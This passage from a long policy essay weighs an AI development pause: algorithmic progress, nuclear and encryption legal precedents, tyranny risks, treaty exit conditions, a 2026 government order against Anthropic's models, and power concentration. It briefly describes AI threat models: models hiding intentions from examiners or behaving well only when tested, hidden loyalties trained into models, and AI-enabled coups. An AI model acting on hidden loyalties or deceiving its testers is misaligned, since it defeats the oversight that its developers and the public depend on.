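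The best reply is that new ideas often show their value only when they are run with a lot of computing power. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained transformers and an older kind of network at different sizes. The older network needed about 8 times as much computing as the transformer to reach an easy target, and about 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Because the transformer's advantage grew with scale, a small experiment would have shown only part of it. They concluded that improvements from 2012 to 2023 had raised the efficiency of small training runs less than 100-fold, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold overall.

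A hundredfold gain over those 11 years is only about 1.5-fold a year. At that pace, after two years about 7 chips could do what 16 chips could do when the limit was set, and the ban on large runs would take 11 years to weaken a hundredfold. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* similarly reports that the largest advances took a lot of computing to develop and confirm. Someone working at home might have the right idea but no way to confirm it. If they tested it on a large cluster, inspectors reviewing the code there would have a chance to notice the new method.

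This reply has weaknesses too. Ho notes that Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments only up to about 10^18 operations, a ten-thousandth of what the draft would let anyone do unsupervised, and extrapolated from there. They also did not test better training data. Barnett's count leaves out failed experiments, so it understates how much computing the research used. But it could also overstate how much research requires, because researchers short of computing might learn to use it more carefully.

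Fear of prosecution would slow research as well. Scher guesses that a ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative. If effort fell to 10 per cent and progress slowed in proportion, computing needs would drop by about 10 per cent a year instead of two-thirds, and a hundredfold fall would take about 42 years. Progress might slow less than that, because those who carried on might be the most committed researchers and the easiest discoveries might still be available.

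On this evidence, a ban would probably slow private research a great deal, but not stop it, while people still do most of the work. Once AI systems can do the research, a ban is much less likely to have that effect, because the threat of prison doesn't deter copies of a model running on hidden chips. METR's finding that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research therefore weakens the case for restricting human researchers later, and strengthens the case for acting early if governments intend to act at all.

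### Nuclear secrets as a precedent

Supporters of research limits can point to the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made all data about the design and manufacture of atomic weapons secret unless officials released it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because the restriction applies from the moment someone thinks of it, even a private person with no access to government files. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid inventors to disclose a patent application that threatens national security, and officials have issued hundreds of secrecy orders for cryptography.

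The nuclear rules show that a democracy can keep part of a science secret for 80 years while its universities go on teaching physics. They are much weaker evidence that secrecy stops a technology. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design an atomic bomb from public sources, and within three years they produced a credible design. Building a bomb still required uranium or plutonium, which remained hard to get, whereas better AI methods reduce the number of chips needed. Much of the knowledge about AI is already public, while most nuclear secrets began inside a government project.

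A court considered the nuclear rule in 1979, when *The Progressive*, an American magazine, planned to publish Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had relied on unclassified documents and interviews. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked the article, reasoning that wrongly allowing it might contribute to nuclear war, while wrongly blocking it would restrict the magazine's freedom for a time. About six months later the government dropped the case because other people had published similar information, and the article appeared.

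The injunction shows that an American judge may stop a publication if the feared harm is severe enough. It settles little else, because no higher court ruled on whether "born secret" is constitutional. The outcome also weakens the case for suppressing AI methods, because Morland had worked out the design himself and the order failed as soon as others did the same.

### Code as speech and the right to compute

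Encryption provides the opposing precedent. Until 1996 the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition, so people needed a licence to export it, and posting it online counted as export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper about it. Officials told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued.

A trial judge held in 1996 that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech under the First Amendment. In 1999 an appeals panel ruled two to one that the licensing system unconstitutionally restrained speech in advance because it gave officials too much discretion and allowed too little court review of their refusals. The full appeals court withdrew that ruling when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before any rehearing. In 2000 a different appeals court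 held in Junger v. Daley that the First Amendment protects source code but said courts should also consider what the code can do.

Bernstein's case is therefore persuasive rather than binding, but it suggests how a court might view Scher's proposed review of papers before publication, or a treaty official's power to change the list of forbidden topics. Putting the rules in a treaty wouldn't avoid this problem, since a plurality of the Supreme Court said in Reid v. Covert (1957) that a treaty can't override constitutional rights. Supporters would have to persuade judges that the danger was grave and the restriction narrow.

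The encryption cases offer much less guidance on limits on training. Publishing a training method communicates an idea, whereas running it for months on thousands of chips is closer to operating a factory. A court could protect publication of the method and still allow limits on training runs. No American court has yet ruled on a ban on training runs, so this distinction is not settled law.

Some lawmakers also want to protect private computing. In April 2025 Montana adopted the first state law of this kind, the Right to Compute Act. The Act treats restrictions on privately owning or using computers for lawful purposes as a threat to the rights to property and free expression. State and local governments may impose them only if they are demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. Legislators elsewhere, including in New Hampshire, have proposed similar protections.

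Montana's law would not block a national pause, because valid federal laws and treaties override state law. It also does not make computing an absolute right, and the state might meet the law's test by showing that a small, specific limit was necessary to prevent a catastrophe. The law matters mainly because it puts the burden of proof on the government, whereas the precautionary case puts it on developers. It also gives owners of ordinary computers a right they can claim before any rule applies to them.

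Companies can reduce the spread of knowledge without a ban on publishing. Frontier developers already keep many of their best methods secret, and Scher recommends that they guard these methods better against theft. Nobody loses a right to speak if a company chooses not to publish. But academics and small groups can still publish their own discoveries, and Barnett notes that even frontier companies still publish research on training across separate sites.

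A pause that lasted for years would therefore face a growing legal problem in the United States. Limits on very large training runs restrict few people and probably have the best chance in court, but they would steadily become less effective as training capable models took less computing power. The government would then have to rely more on restricting what researchers may publish, where the Constitution protects them most.

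## Whether a pause would lead to permanent authoritarian rule

American courts might protect researchers from some limits, but a worldwide pause would also apply in countries whose courts can't overrule the government. Several opponents think a long pause would end in a permanent worldwide tyranny, a catastrophe comparable to the one supporters of a pause want to prevent. They argue that a lasting pause needs enforcement in every country, since any country that kept developing AI might build superintelligence by itself. They expect enforcement to grow more intrusive as dangerous AI becomes cheaper to build, and they think officials would not give up those powers afterwards.

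The argument succeeds only if every step holds, and it hardly applies to a pause that actually ends after a few months.

### Why a long pause might need a world government

Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) is the fullest version of the argument written for the 2023 debate. (He is not Peter Barnett, who estimated how much computing AI research needs.) He put the chance of an indefinite pause at between 10 and 50 per cent, defining it as legal restrictions that hold back the spread of advanced AI for more than ten extra years and have no predictable end date.

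Barnett compares enforcing an AI pause to stopping tax havens. Governments would collect more money if every country taxed capital at a reasonable rate, but some countries keep their rates low to attract it, and repeated attempts to stop them have failed. A country that broke an AI pause would gain far more than a tax haven does. Barnett thinks it might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. He concludes that a long pause would probably need a world government, and perhaps wars against countries that refused to join.

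The comparison with tax havens leaves out how much other countries would care. A tax haven only costs its neighbours money, but governments that believed a foreign training run could kill their citizens would press much harder to stop it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, which includes a provision for bombing data centres, assumes they would. That pressure makes cheating less attractive, but it doesn't make a pause seem more peaceful.

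Barnett expects surveillance within each country to grow too. The human brain runs on about 12 watts, so he sees no reason why human-level AI should always need a data centre. He cites an estimate that training such a system might eventually take about 10^24 operations, an amount of computing that cost roughly $1 million in 2023. Even if an international ban made chips 11 times more expensive, he thinks falling hardware prices could offset the increase within about a decade. Limits on research would also mean policing what is ordinarily free speech.

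Robin Hanson reaches a similar conclusion in *AI Pause Regs Look Risky* (2026). He estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year for four years. An agency that regulated every system above a fixed level of ability would therefore have more companies and countries to regulate each year. Because no clear line separates AI from other software, he fears the agency would end up regulating most software and hardware.

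An agency could instead regulate only the most powerful systems at any given time and relax the rules for older ones. Hanson thinks this would work only if the rules hardly slowed the leaders. If the agency held them back, other developers would catch up, and more and more of them would fall under the rules. He adds that existing global regulators can do little more than scold or nudge governments, so a regulator that could force governments to comply would in effect be a world government.

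Limits on research and chip design could slow this spread, so Hanson's argument works best against supporters who reject such limits.

### Bostrom's freedom tag

Critics who expect a pause to lead to worldwide surveillance often cite Nick Bostrom. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If somebody found a way to destroy a city with household materials, some people would use it whatever the punishment, so a government would have to watch everyone closely enough to stop them in time.

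Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a device worn around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software would analyse the recordings, and an officer would check anything suspicious and could send the police. He supposes the system might cost about $140 per person a year, or roughly $1.2 trillion for today's population. A strong global authority would have to make every country take part, including those that refused because they valued privacy.

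An AI pause would require the kind of mass surveillance Bostrom describes only if one person could build catastrophic AI at home. As long as that takes thousands of chips, inspectors can monitor data centres without monitoring everyone else's conversations. But if the cost of building it kept falling and governments were determined never to let the pause fail, they might end up with something like Bostrom's system.

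Bostrom thinks the danger of "black balls", technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them, is a considerable reason to strengthen policing and global governance, but he doesn't say whether it outweighs the reasons against. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and if a harmful ideology captured a world government, the result could be "game over for political progress". He also argues that a system of surveillance and global governance would take years to build, so governments that waited until they needed it might be too late. If they built it early and kept it on standby, they would make oppression more likely even if the emergency never came.

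Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, has a theory that fear would bring such a government to power. In an interview with the Hoover Institution recorded in October 2024, he used the Antichrist of Christian prophecy to stand for a person or system that seeks to rule the whole world. He argued that people who are frightened enough of nuclear war, pandemics or AI will accept a world state that offers them "peace and safety". To stop AI, he said, that state would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere".

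Thiel thinks people should worry about both catastrophe and world government, but more about world government because nobody else worries about it. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet at his 'Antichrist' theory* that Thiel and his co-author Sam Wolfe have since argued that some AI safety researchers are the Antichrist's unwitting "legionnaires". Lichtenberg objects that this Antichrist closely resembles the people who want to regulate Thiel's businesses. He adds that nobody can debate a regulation in good faith with opponents who believe its supporters serve the Antichrist.

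Thiel's point about fear doesn't depend on his theology. Frightened people accept powers they would otherwise refuse, so a would-be tyrant has a motive to exaggerate a danger. But people would also fear a real danger, so their fear isn't evidence that the danger is either real or exaggerated. It is still a reason to look closely at the powers officials ask for. Thiel is wrong that nobody else worries about world government, since Barnett, Hanson and Nora Belrose all do.

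### What nuclear treaties show

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares address this concern in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that governments can already ban dangerous technology and have banned chemical weapons. They argue that another ban would greatly affect the AI industry but add little to state power, and that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism. Their proposed ban would also stop governments from building superintelligence for themselves.

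The nuclear precedent offers some reassurance that a pause would not lead to tyranny, but less that it would prevent dangerous AI from being built. The Washington Free Beacon notes that there were five recognised nuclear powers when the Non-Proliferation Treaty was ratified, and that four more countries have since acquired the bomb. Israel probably had one before the treaty, so the true number may be three. Nuclear inspections could remain fairly limited partly because the world survived these failures. Supporters of a pause think a single unauthorised superintelligence could kill everyone, which would justify much stricter enforcement than any nuclear treaty has had.

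Inspectors would not need to catch every violation, because a secret project that trained a model slightly above the legal limit would still be far from superintelligence. The further the limit is below the dangerous level, the more violations inspectors can safely miss.

AI chips are also harder than uranium to control without watching their users. Large quantities of uranium are mostly useful for making electricity or bombs, and inspectors can check that a power station isn't diverting uranium without knowing what people do with the electricity. Chips are general-purpose, so officials may need to know what someone is computing to tell a dangerous use from a harmless one.

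Yudkowsky and Soares's reply depends on governments acting soon. They accept that people might be able to do meaningful AI development on a laptop in perhaps ten years if chips and methods keep improving, but think governments can prevent that improvement. If they are right, a ban would be far more noticeable to AI researchers and chip designers than to ordinary people, who would notice little. If governments started ten years late, or if private researchers kept finding better methods, Yudkowsky and Soares could no longer promise a ban that hardly intrudes on ordinary people.

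### Would people abandon the pause first?

A commenter on Matthew Barnett's essay accepted, for the sake of argument, that an indefinite pause would require global totalitarianism, but doubted that totalitarianism would follow, because people and governments would almost certainly give up the pause first. The commenter found it hard to imagine Western countries agreeing to the surveillance Bostrom describes, or letting other countries impose it on them.

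Barnett answered that about 26 per cent of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies. Governments have also grown much larger over the last two centuries. National totalitarianism is therefore fairly common, though no one has yet imposed it on the whole world.

The history of arms treaties supports the commenter's view. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys treaties that limited weapons and pollution. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 restricted the size and guns of warships until Japan gave notice that it would leave. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Russia suspended its participation in New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, and the treaty has since expired. None of these limits led to a world government, and they ended when a major power no longer wanted them.

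But this doesn't help people who want a pause to work. In a note added to *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose says she thinks governments probably couldn't establish a global pause that achieved its aims, and that if they could, enforcing it would raise the risk of permanent tyranny too much. Supporters who answer the tyranny objection by predicting that the pause would collapse are conceding her first objection, that it wouldn't achieve its aims.

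A pause might also become tyrannical gradually, so that people never face an obvious choice between tyranny and ending it. Officials might reduce the number of chips a person could own from 16 to 8, then require internet companies to report suspicious traffic, then extend inspections to universities. Each measure might seem a small sacrifice to avoid extinction, especially to people who had already accepted the previous one. Voters are most likely to refuse if the government has to ask them to renew all these powers at once.

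### How would anyone know it was time to stop?

Matthew Barnett describes three ways a pause could become indefinite. Governments could ban AI openly, as many have banned human cloning. They could make the rules so strict that almost nobody could comply. Or they could keep extending a temporary pause, which he thinks would happen by default if developers had to prove their systems safe. He doubts that developers could meet that standard in decades, or perhaps even centuries, because an AI system might hide its intentions from its examiners. Meanwhile, the compute overhang would grow, making a restart more frightening each year. People worried about losing their jobs might also campaign to keep the ban.

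David Manheim, who supported a moratorium in the 2023 debate, replied beneath Barnett's essay that researchers could continue safety work during a pause, and governments could allow particular kinds of AI once experts judged them safe. But he wanted restrictions on systems that aren't "pretty rigorously provably safe" to be permanent, like aircraft regulation, which hasn't stopped airlines from flying.

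Bostrom calls a pause that never ends a "permaban" and suggests how one could happen without anybody wanting it. Healthy middle-aged people might reasonably prefer to wait a few decades for safer AI, while old or seriously ill people might want its medical benefits sooner. If those in charge were always healthy enough to wait, each new group of leaders would have its own reasons to delay. Competition between developers would normally prevent this, but a single international body with broad discretion would have no competitors.

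Katja Grace, an AI researcher who wants to stop dangerous AI, finds these fears baffling. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she compares them to a person on fire who refuses to be put out in case he can never get warm again. She argues that if AI is so valuable, people won't forget about it. The history of nuclear power partly supports her, because people didn't forget about it, but its revival took more than 30 years. Barnett notes that American nuclear capacity has been roughly flat since 1990, in part because regulators kept adding restrictions. In 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy electricity from a reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner planned to restart.

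#### Finke's conditions for raising the limit

The best protection against a permanent ban may be to agree in advance how the pause would end. Finke found that none of the treaties he surveyed set conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mainly covered what would happen if a country wanted to leave early.

He considers an agreement that limits the computing power used to train AI, and proposes raising the limit gradually as countries meet agreed conditions. A good condition should be accurate, meaning that countries meet it only when the danger has fallen. Countries should also be able to verify that they have met it and keep enough sovereignty to leave if their views change, and there should be some precedent for it in earlier treaties. The table gives his ratings.

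| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition written down | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of one global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
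| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

The only condition Finke rates high for accuracy is progress in safety and preparedness. He doesn't recommend a specific measure of progress because nobody has agreed on one. Experts could vote on whether AI was safe enough, though governments might distrust their judgement. Researchers could list technical problems to solve first, such as explaining a model's outputs by what happens inside it. Companies would have an incentive to satisfy the letter of any condition without reducing the risk. Under the incident condition, someone who wanted to prolong the pause could deliberately cause an incident.

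He recommends a five-year agreement that would set up an organisation to propose the conditions for relaxing the limit. If the countries couldn't agree on its proposals within the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could leave with four months' notice, about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a leading data centre. That would give the others time to respond if a country outside the agreement started to catch up.

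Under the Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement, the prohibition on superintelligence continues until there is scientific consensus and public support, so disagreement prolongs it. Under Finke's plan, the pause ends unless countries agree to extend it, which makes a permanent ban much less likely. But one government could then end the pause while the systems were still unsafe by refusing to extend it. Critics who fear tyranny may insist on this rule even if supporters who believe the danger is extreme find it unacceptable.

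### Halts that ended and bans that lasted

Matthew Barnett sorts earlier moratoriums into those that governments or scientists quickly lifted and those that became lasting bans. In July 1974 a group of American biologists asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, because they feared creating dangerous microbes. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with safety measures matched to the risk. The US government issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them as researchers gained experience.

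In October 2014 the US government stopped funding gain-of-function experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the halt in December 2017 and introduced a special review for risky proposals. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another pause in funding dangerous gain-of-function research. Officials can therefore end a research pause and later impose a new one.

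Each halt covered a small field and set a definite task to finish before work resumed. The biologists had to assess the hazards, and the government had to design a review. Neither halt needed much policing, because the biologists volunteered and the government withheld its own money. An AI pause would restrict a much more profitable activity that companies pay for themselves.

The lasting bans Barnett cites include those on above-ground nuclear tests, human cloning and editing genes that people pass on to their children. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in 1958, but the Soviet Union started again in 1961. A 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but still allowed them underground. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had helped create gene-edited babies, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison.

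The bans on atmospheric nuclear tests and human cloning have not led to authoritarian rule. Other countries can detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere from far away, and few people want to clone themselves, so governments could keep the bans in place for decades with ordinary laws and fairly little surveillance. The precedent is much weaker for AI, because demand is enormous and small training runs are hard to detect. It applies best to very large data centres, which are easy to find.

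Barnett's most worrying example is Germany. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, its government suspended the use of its older nuclear power stations for three months. Parliament then voted to phase out nuclear power, and the last three reactors closed in 2023. The temporary pause became permanent, but Germany did not become a police state, and voters could have elected a government that reversed the decision. A pause on AI could likewise last far too long, and do people a great deal of harm, without making them less free to vote or criticise the government.

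### The order against Anthropic in June 2026

The US government's treatment of Anthropic is more recent evidence of how officials use discretionary power over AI. According to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026), a 2 June executive order created a voluntary review in which the government could examine certain advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing or advance approval.

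Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the order included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality on that scale, so it shut the models down for everyone, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

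The government's reason was that a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was. Outsiders couldn't easily judge this because, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out, the government did not publish the order. Anthropic said only that the order cited "national security authorities".

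The legal basis was doubtful as well. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the action as an unprecedented use of export control laws, which normally cover sensitive goods and technology. American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. But an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls the law a "strained fit", because the answers a model might give do not exist yet. The government could have placed the models on its list of controlled items instead. A Biden administration rule would have created a category for them, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025.

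On 26 June officials let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June they lifted the restrictions entirely. Frenkel and Swanson's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, in the letter ending the restrictions, reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. The commitments also cover unreleased models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US lifts* (2026) reports that the company agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for them. Neither side explained what technical changes had satisfied the government.

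OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Sam Altman, who accepted extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

Some also suspect political bias, though no one has proved it. In February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the government use them for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the June order gave the company even less process than the voluntary scheme.

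The shutdown supports the claim that officials don't fully give back such powers. It lasted only 18 days, but the government came away with promises about future models and a threat it could repeat. The comparison with a pause is imperfect because the order stopped people from using finished models but didn't restrict training. The shutdown also doesn't show that a pause law would make matters worse. The government acted without one, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect, and a law with published criteria might have limited what it could do.

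### Narrow powers and outside checks

The June case suggests some safeguards for a pause. The government would have to publish its orders and the standard behind them, and a company could ask a court to review an order within days. Orders would expire unless officials justified them again, and independent inspectors would report on the officials as well as the companies. None of these would stop a government from using its older emergency powers, so a pause law would have to say that it replaced them for AI.

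An international pause would not have to create a single world authority. Astral Codex Ten describes a plan by Manheim in which countries would take hostile action, such as restricting chip exports, only against countries that neither cooperated with his proposed regulator nor set up their own. Each country would keep its own police and courts, although the most powerful countries would probably decide whose regulator was good enough.

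The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty provides another kind of check by requiring the United States and China to agree on many decisions. This would make it hard for either country to turn the system against the other. But they could still agree to use it against everyone else, and citizens of either country might find that the other government had no interest in protecting them. People would be better protected by checks they could use directly when harmed.

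### How bad would a permanent tyranny be?

Belrose regards permanent global tyranny as an existential risk, like extinction, and some people think it could be worse than extinction. National tyrannies have often fallen because of foreign enemies, rebellion, or the example of freer countries nearby, but a global one would have no foreign enemies or freer neighbours. Thiel compares it to an East Germany that no one could escape. Matthew Barnett adds that the damage could outlast the regime, since East and West Germans still differ politically more than 30 years after reunification.

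Unlike extinction, tyranny may not be permanent, because rulers die, their successors quarrel, and living people can still change things. Barnett himself would accept a global police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he thinks the evidence must be very strong, and in 2023 he didn't think it was. He cites Bertrand Russell, who argued between 1945 and 1948 that the West should threaten Moscow with nuclear attack unless it accepted a world government. The nuclear war that Russell feared never happened, and he later changed his mind.

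Russell's mistake is a good warning against extreme remedies, but it doesn't show that the danger was small. Finke notes that President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the Cuban Missile Crisis leading to nuclear war at one in three or higher. The world may have avoided nuclear war by luck.

The argument depends heavily on what governments would do when enforcement became difficult. Suppose, for illustration, that a pause has a 30 per cent chance of becoming indefinite, the middle of Barnett's range. Suppose also that governments would then have a 10 per cent chance of creating a worldwide police state instead of giving up, and that the police state would have a 50 per cent chance of being permanent. The chance of permanent tyranny would be 1.5 per cent. If governments were 60 per cent likely to create the police state, it would be 9 per cent.

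If the pause reduces the risk of extinction from 10 per cent to 8 per cent, and permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction, the pause is worth it only if it adds less than 2 percentage points to the risk of tyranny. It meets that test with the first estimate and fails by a wide margin with the second. If tyranny is half as bad as extinction, the limit rises to 4 points, but the results are the same. A short pause with a reliable end date does much better, because the 30 per cent falls towards zero, though it may also reduce the risk of extinction by less. The risk that AI would have brought about tyranny without a pause should also be subtracted from the risk the pause adds.

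## Whether AI without a pause would concentrate more power

Supporters of a pause argue that a race to superintelligence threatens freedom more than a pause would. They fear that decisive economic, political or military power could pass to very few people or one institution.

Scher and colleagues concede that parts of their draft treaty could help an authoritarian government by gathering AI chips in known places, monitoring training runs and tracking researchers. But they think going on without a treaty is far more dangerous. In their view, a private company would probably build the first superintelligence, perhaps with government agencies and with little public oversight, and "perhaps 1-10 individuals" would control it. They don't explain how they reached that range, though it fits a chief executive, a few senior colleagues and perhaps a president. To limit abuse of the treaty itself, they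 suggest shared control among several countries, narrowly defined powers and openness about how officials use them.

Their comparison assumes that somebody can control the first superintelligence, since nobody gains power from a system they can't control. People who expect alignment to fail should therefore mainly fear the AI, while optimists such as Belrose have more reason to fear its owners. Showing that AI will follow instructions would rebut the loss-of-control argument for a pause but strengthen the argument about concentration of power.

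### A small group with the strongest AI

Power is already very unequal. *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025) notes that almost 6 billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, and that the three richest men own more than $1 trillion between them. But nobody is close to ruling everyone. Over 2 billion people live in electoral democracies, and no company earns even 1 per cent of the world's income.

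Taking over a country has always required many willing helpers, such as officers, soldiers, civil servants and broadcasters. Researchers studying AI-enabled coups examine how a small group could do without them. A head of state might deploy military AI that obeys him personally, even when his orders are illegal. A developer might train a hidden loyalty into a model, which would still serve the developer after an army bought it. Or a few people might keep the strongest model to themselves and use it to plan, hack and persuade on a scale nobody else could match. Testers might miss a hidden loyalty, as they might miss misalignment, because a model that recognises a test can behave well during it and act differently later.

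Nobody has attempted a coup like this, so the evidence concerns what AI can do and how people might use it. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that models can get into real computer systems, but that is still far from seizing a state. A plotter would also be taking a great risk, because he would have to trust the AI when he had the fewest people to check it, and it might end up in charge instead.

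Hadshar thinks a takeover might not need a coup. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, she described an America where AI has made people rich and the candidate who offers the nicest benefits wins each election. Behind the scenes, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. Her interviewer, Qureshi, quotes her as doubting that checks and balances, which evolved over centuries at human speed, will still work at AI speed. An AI workforce that ran 50 times faster than people would do a year's work in about a week, while a court might take months to hear one case.

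Competition is the main reason to doubt these scenarios. Leads in AI are short, and several companies with similar systems could restrain one another, as Hanson expects. A short lead would matter more if AI systems were rapidly improving themselves, because they might then make several years' worth of progress in a few months. Even if five companies competed, five small groups would still make the decisions.

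### Soldiers who refuse and taxpayers whom rulers need

*Liberty by Design*, an online book about governing a society that runs on machines, calls the conscience of ordinary staff an "implicit guardrail". Institutions avoid some crimes because employees might refuse to take part or tell the public. The book argues that most soldiers would never fire on civilians even under orders, but a commander with a fully automated army wouldn't need their cooperation.

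In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power and wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament building. The unit refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. But refusal doesn't always work. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. Other units opened fire, and a court martial later sent him to prison.

Rulers also need their subjects' money and skills. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this need has done much to make states serve people, perhaps more than elections have. Governments that relied on taxing workers had reason to educate them and eventually to give them a say. South Korea and Taiwan, for example, invested in education under autocratic rule and became democracies about two generations later. States that rely on oil revenue have less need to tax their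 citizens and tend to listen to them less. If AI systems came to do most of the work, governments could rely on taxes from AI companies in much the same way.

Surveillance also used to require many people. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff, or about one for every 180 people in the country, in addition to its informers. AI can read messages and watch cameras without so many staff. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state with advanced enough AI might predict protests and shut them down before they could put any pressure on it.

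Today a company can sometimes refuse the government, as Anthropic did over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. But the government could turn to other suppliers, and if it had a strong model of its own, it wouldn't need a willing company.

A pause would deal with only part of this. It could delay the AI that might replace police officers, but under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, police could keep watching people with existing models, which are already good at reading messages and recognising faces. Surveillance laws would address that danger more directly.

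### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues think that humans could lose control even if no one plotted to take it and every AI system did what its owner asked. Consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of the American economy, and roughly 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century. Companies mostly serve people because people have money to spend, which they earn because companies need their work.

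If AI did the work more cheaply than people, companies that kept human staff and managers would lose to those that didn't. Wages would shrink, and shoppers, strikers and trade unions would lose influence. People might still grow richer through shares or a state income while making fewer and fewer decisions. In a worse case, AI companies could outbid them for land and energy until people could not afford necessities.

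The obvious remedy, taxing AI companies and sharing out the money, would make more people depend on the state for their income. That would reduce their power over the state and increase its power over them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the problem moves from the economy to politics. They see a similar danger in asking governments to protect culture from AI, because officials would then decide what people may say and watch.

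Their suggestions include compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on what AI may own, and heavier taxes on AI revenue. They expect these limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get round it, and a country that gives up AI's gains on its own may fall behind countries that don't. They don't propose a pause, but they want international coordination for the same reason pause supporters give for wanting a treaty.

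*Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique from August 2026, notes that these gradual accounts all assume AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose influence. This is a fair point, since people who are losing their jobs can still vote and strike, and might interrupt the process before they lose the power to do so. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that a booming economy could hide the loss of influence. That would make their theory hard to refute, but they also suggest ways to measure the change, such as the share of major company decisions that AI makes and the share of popular films, writing and music that humans produce. If those shares stayed steady as AI improved, their theory would look much weaker.

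### The dispute over "handoverism"

Some people in the industry reportedly think humans should let AI systems take charge, a view critics call "handoverism".

Dean Ball, who argued against a ban in the debate with Tegmark, has since become head of strategic futures at OpenAI. In a lecture at Harvard on 22 October 2026, he attacked what he called the industry's "silent consensus" that AI will surpass human intelligence and increasingly run companies and governments. He said people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

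Ball's essay *The Silent Consensus*, which OpenAI published as his personal view, describes a hypothetical company whose AI does the research, negotiates the contracts, allocates the capital and runs the factories. If human involvement only slows the company down, its owners have a strong reason to hand over control. Once enough companies do the same, markets may serve the demands of machines as much as those of people. In every version of this scenario, humans no longer have the final say. They might still live very well if the machines cared about them, or a few might hold extraordinary wealth while everyone else lost influence.

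Ball "despises" this consensus and thinks people who hold it exaggerate how fast AI displaces people. He said they would have predicted, five or ten years ago, that AI as capable as today's would cause far more unemployment than it has. But he conceded that if autonomous companies began to outcompete human ones, many basic principles of liberalism might have to be abandoned.

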